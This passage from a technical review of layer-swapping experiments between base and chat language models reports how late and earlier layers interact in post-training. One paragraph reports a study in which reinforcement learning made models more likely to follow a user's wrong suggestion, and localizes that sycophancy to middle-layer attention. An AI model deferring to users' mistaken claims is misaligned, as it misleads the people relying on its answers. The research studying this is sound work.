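| Base MLPs into the chat model | −0.10 | −0.23 | −0.51 |

*Change in nats, averaged over five pairs.*

Chat models have the larger gap, so exchanging the late window moves each model towards the other. The shift has the same direction in all five pairs, but Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B account for about two thirds of both averages. In OLMo 2 7B, the late exchanges change the gap by only +0.18 and −0.14 nats.

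The measurement is somewhat biased toward the late window, because that window includes the last 20% of the layers, where Zhou measures the gap. A late swap changes those layers directly, while an early swap can only change their input. Zhou also measures the gap against each hybrid's own final prediction, so a base model with chat MLPs might settle on its prediction later without predicting what the chat model would.

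Zhou tested the effect on freely generated text in Gemma 3 4B, chosen because late exchanges had large effects in both directions. In blind comparisons on assistant-style prompts, a judge preferred the unmodified chat model to a version with the base model's late MLPs 94.7% of the time. The average score for writing like an assistant fell from 4.73 to 3.93 with the late base MLPs, but was 4.75 with the early ones. Accuracy changed little on multiple-choice and reasoning questions, though the samples were small (60 and 40 questions). Gemma's chat model therefore needs its late MLPs to reply in its usual manner, but this doesn't show that they would be enough to make the base model reply that way.

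### A random control and a weaker second result

Late layers are so close to the output that any sizeable change there might increase the gap. To test this, Zhou replaced the real late change in the residual stream with matched random changes, using 120 prompts per pair. The real change increased the gap by 0.327 nats, compared with 0.003 for the random changes.

This rules out the simplest form of the objection, but a random change is a weak control. In a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so a random change has little effect along the few directions that matter for the output. A harder test would be to insert late MLPs from a model fine-tuned on something other than chat, such as legal texts.

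Zhou also repeated the exchanges with six overlapping windows, on 600 prompts and 128 fixed tokens per prompt. The outcome is again the change in the gap over the last 20% of the layers, in nats:

| Window | Chat MLPs into base | Base MLPs into chat |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width window before the late one | −0.001 | −0.384 |
| Full late window | +0.070 | −0.625 |
| Front half of the late window | +0.008 | −0.352 |
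| Centre half | +0.022 | −0.352 |
| Last half | +0.050 | −0.443 |
| Last quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 |

The effect of putting late chat MLPs into the base model fell from +0.34 to +0.070 (interval −0.048 to 0.189). Zhou doesn't explain the drop. Averaged over the whole late window, the gap still grew by 0.365 nats (0.108 to 0.629), so most of the added delay was in the window's lower layers and had largely disappeared by the last ones.

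The reverse exchange gave stronger evidence, at −0.625 nats (−1.076 to −0.201). But a window just before the late one gave −0.384, about the same as the half-width windows inside the late window, so the late layers have no clear advantage at equal width. Zhou therefore describes the late window as the strongest of those tested and says there is no evidence of a sharp boundary.

Swapping late base MLPs into the chat model reliably removes some of its delay, but swapping late chat MLPs into the base model doesn't reliably create the delay there. We would expect this if the late chat MLPs depend on changes in earlier layers.

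### Crossing earlier states with late layers

Zhou's "Same Targets, Different Computation" tests that dependence directly. It splits both models at the same layer, about 60% of the way up (layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B), and runs all four combinations of the two models' earlier and late layers. The late part now includes attention as well as MLP blocks. The late layers receive the earlier layers' residual-stream vectors at every token position and do all the remaining computation themselves.

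The score comes from the first position where the two complete models choose different tokens. Let $U$ be the state from the earlier layers, $L$ the late layers, and $t_{\text{chat}}$ and $t_{\text{base}}$ the tokens that the two models choose:

$$Y(U,L) = \text{logit}(t_{\text{chat}}) - \text{logit}(t_{\text{base}})$$

Replacing the base model's late layers with the chat model's has one effect on the base model's earlier state and another on the chat model's:

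$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{base}})$$

$$\Delta_{\text{chat}} = Y(U_{\text{chat}},L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{chat}},L_{\text{base}})$$

The interaction, $I = \Delta_{\text{chat}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$, is near zero if the late layers have the same effect whichever model supplies their input, and positive if they have a larger effect when the input comes from the chat model's own earlier layers.

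Zhou ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 32B, with 600 prompts each. A difference in logits is the logarithm of the odds between two tokens, so the averages also translate into factors:

| Quantity | Logits | Factor on the odds of the chat model's token |
|---|---|---|
| Late chat layers on the base model's state | 0.759 | 2.1 |
| Late chat layers on the chat model's state | 2.439 | 11.5 |
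| Interaction | 1.680 | 5.4 |

The late chat layers have only 31% as much effect when run on the base model's state as they have in the chat model. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.25 in Llama to 2.53 in Mistral. All four combinations used the chat model's readout, but using the base model's readout instead gave almost the same average interaction, 1.704.

The interaction doesn't belong to the late layers alone. Rearranging its four terms gives

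$$I = \big[Y(U_{\text{chat}},L_{\text{chat}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{chat}})\big] - \big[Y(U_{\text{chat}},L_{\text{base}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}},L_{\text{base}})\big]$$

In this form, the interaction is the extra effect the chat model's earlier layers have when followed by its own late layers rather than the base model's. Swapping either set of layers changes the effect of the other by the same amount.

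Running the chat model's late layers on the base model's state changed the top token in 48.6% of cases, but put the chat model's token first in only 22.3% of cases. Running the base model's late layers on the chat model's state left the top token unchanged in 47.1% of cases. The complete chat model ranks its own token first at these positions, so the unchanged token must be the chat model's in nearly all of those cases. By this count, the chat model's earlier layers alone produce its token about twice as often as its late layers alone, although the earlier layers also make up more of the network.

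### Could the hybrids simply be confused?

A hybrid may work badly because its parts don't fit together, and this alone could create a positive interaction. Suppose the chat model's token scores 3 logits higher than the base model's token in the chat model, 1.3 lower in the base model, and, because of the mismatch, the same in both hybrids. Then $\Delta_{\text{base}} = 0 - (-1.3) = 1.3$, $\Delta_{\text{chat}} = 3 - 0 = 3$, and the interaction is 1.7.

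The two models' layers might fit together poorly because their vectors use different coordinates. Zhou tested this by fitting a rotation on half of the prompts to align the vectors. On the other half, the rotation left the interaction almost unchanged (1.609 before and 1.615 after), so a simple difference in coordinates doesn't explain it. The hybrids also often choose the chat model's token, which they wouldn't do if the swap had thoroughly disrupted their processing. Milder disruption could still account for part of the 1.680 logits.

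The exact cut matters less, since the interaction was positive in all five pairs at every cut, so even the last block works better on the chat model's state. The interaction was 1.67 logits when Zhou cut the models at 40% of the depth, 1.15 at 80%, and 0.34 when Zhou swapped only the last block. Some of this decline is expected, because a higher cut leaves fewer layers to swap.

The interaction averages 1.680 at the first position where the models' predictions differ. It is smaller at later positions where they differ, so this average does not apply to every token in a reply.

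### A mathematics model whose late layers work on the base state

A large late effect doesn't always come with a large interaction. On mathematics prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematics, add 3.430 logits when run on the base model's state and 3.275 when run on OpenMath2's own state. The interaction is −0.154, with an interval that includes zero, so the late layers add about as much when the earlier layers haven't been fine-tuned on mathematics.

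Zhou compared seven models trained from the same Llama base on 1,400 mixed prompts:

| Model | Interaction (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu after SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama | 1.39 |
| Meta's chat model | 1.57 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.65 |
| Tulu after DPO | 1.73 |
| Final Tulu model | 2.20 |

The three Tulu rows are successive checkpoints of one model. Most of its interaction appears after SFT, so SFT-only models may not represent fully trained chat models. However, the checkpoints disagree with the base model at different positions and over different tokens, so the rows aren't measured on the same choices.

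Two other models, one trained further on code and the other on biomedical text, had interactions near zero on the mixed prompts. Zhou uses them to argue that further training doesn't produce dependence by itself. Both had improved by almost 5% at predicting text in their own field. But their late layers may have had little effect on the mixed prompts, which alone would make the interaction small. On biomedical prompts, the biomedical model's interaction was 0.28.

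The seven models differ in data, objectives and amount of training, so comparing them can't show why OpenMath2 differs from the others. Zhou raises the possibility that the base model's earlier layers already provide what OpenMath2's late layers need for mathematics, while general chat training requires more preparation.

### Familiar and invented instructions

To isolate one cause, Zhou fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B base models to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed text. One version of each model learned from ordinary instructions, while the other had to learn an arbitrary code for each format, such as "::DAX::". Both versions had the same problems, target answers and training settings, with 1,928 examples each. Every model gave the requested format in at least 99.8% of held-out cases.

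Each version was trained three times with different random seeds. The table gives the interaction at the first token of the answer, in logits:

| Base model | Familiar instruction | Invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.83 | 3.88 | 3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.37 | 9.87 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.58 | 5.71 | 4.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.55 | −2.45 | 2.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.22 | −2.50 | 3.72 |
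| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.82 | 2.91 | 6.73 |

The invented codes increased the interaction in all six comparisons, by 5.56 logits on average in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. A plausible reason is that the base model's earlier layers already represent a request for JSON, so retrained late layers can respond to it. "::DAX::" has no meaning in the base model, and in the fine-tuned model the earlier layers seem to help link it to JSON.

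The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Zhou originally compared the target token with the base model's best alternative under each prompt, but the two prompts gave the same alternative in only 2 of 468 cases. Zhou replaced these with a shared alternative before combining the results. When Zhou used only the target token's logit, the difference was 4.13 in Llama but 2.15 in Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

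Most of the Llama values are also negative, so the late layers contributed more to the target when given the base model's state than when given their own model's state. The experiment therefore shows that dependence on earlier layers is greater with new cues than with familiar ones, but the interaction is not always positive with new cues.

The markers in a chat template resemble such codes when the base model has never seen them. A chat model might then depend more on its earlier layers when its prompt uses the template. The five-pair average can't show this, because Zhou gave those models plain prompts.

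### Evidence from other researchers

Yifan Zhou is the sole author of both papers, and four of the five pairs in the four-way test also appear in the MLP exchanges. This overlap makes independent replication important, especially because the late MLP result shrank when Zhou repeated the experiment. Nobody else seems to have repeated either experiment, but several groups have exchanged parts of related models.

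In Laubrock's test of distinguishing human from AI texts, the Apertus base model had a d′ of 0.43 on textbook summaries, where zero is chance, and its SFT version had −0.04. A model with its first 8 of 32 layers from the SFT version and the rest from the base model scored −0.50, while one with its first 8 from the base model and the rest from the SFT version scored 0.59. In OLMo 2, the first six SFT layers were enough to reproduce the SFT model's lower score.

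SFT had the opposite effect on judgments of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Both base models judged these poorly, and SFT largely corrected their answers. In the layer swaps, this improvement came mainly from layers 9–16. In OLMo 2, a hybrid with the first 8 layers from the base model and the rest from the SFT model kept the improvement, but one with the first 16 from the base model lost it.

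These results suggest that the early and middle layers contribute more to the change than the late ones, but a hybrid can behave differently from both complete models. In Apertus, for example, the hybrid's score of −0.50 is well below that of either complete model. Laubrock also notes that the early weights can carry a difference without being where the model computes it. Both tasks require a one-word judgment, so the late layers may matter more for the style of a longer reply.

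Zhao, Gong and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models and scored the hybrids on benchmarks. The base and SFT models' hidden vectors differed most in the last layers, but replacing the last fifth of OLMo 2 13B's layers lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. These effects are too small to rank the layers, and multiple-choice accuracy hardly measures what chat training changes. Still, a large difference in late-layer hidden vectors needn't have a large effect on answers.

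The middle layers also matter for how easily a user can sway a model. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B before and after their final reinforcement learning stage, which made both models more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Swapping only the attention patterns in six middle layers (10–15 in Tulu and 12–17 in OLMo) moved each checkpoint 61–73% of the way to the other's level. Swapping them in 20 random sets of six layers per model moved it less than 30% of the way. However, these sets left out a later layer that writes the suggestion's effect into the answer. In an earlier test on Tulu, random sets that included this layer moved the checkpoints 63–74% of the way, so the difference between checkpoints can also act through that layer.

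In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) studied refusal by copying MLP blocks from safety-trained models into counterparts without that training. Layers 8–11 were the best first choice in all six searches, but in one of the two model pairs, copying them produced at most 2 refusals to 30 harmful prompts.

The size of the weight changes alone doesn't show which layers are useful either. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied spans of layers from reasoning models into instruction-tuned models with the same architecture. In all 18 comparisons, spans chosen by how the layers' representations had reorganized gave higher average accuracy in mathematics than equally wide spans chosen by the size of the weight change.

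A chat model's late-layer behavior can therefore depend on changes that post-training made in earlier layers. Zhou recommends testing any late change on the earlier-layer states of both the base model and the chat model. This takes one extra forward pass and would have immediately distinguished OpenMath2 from the chat models.
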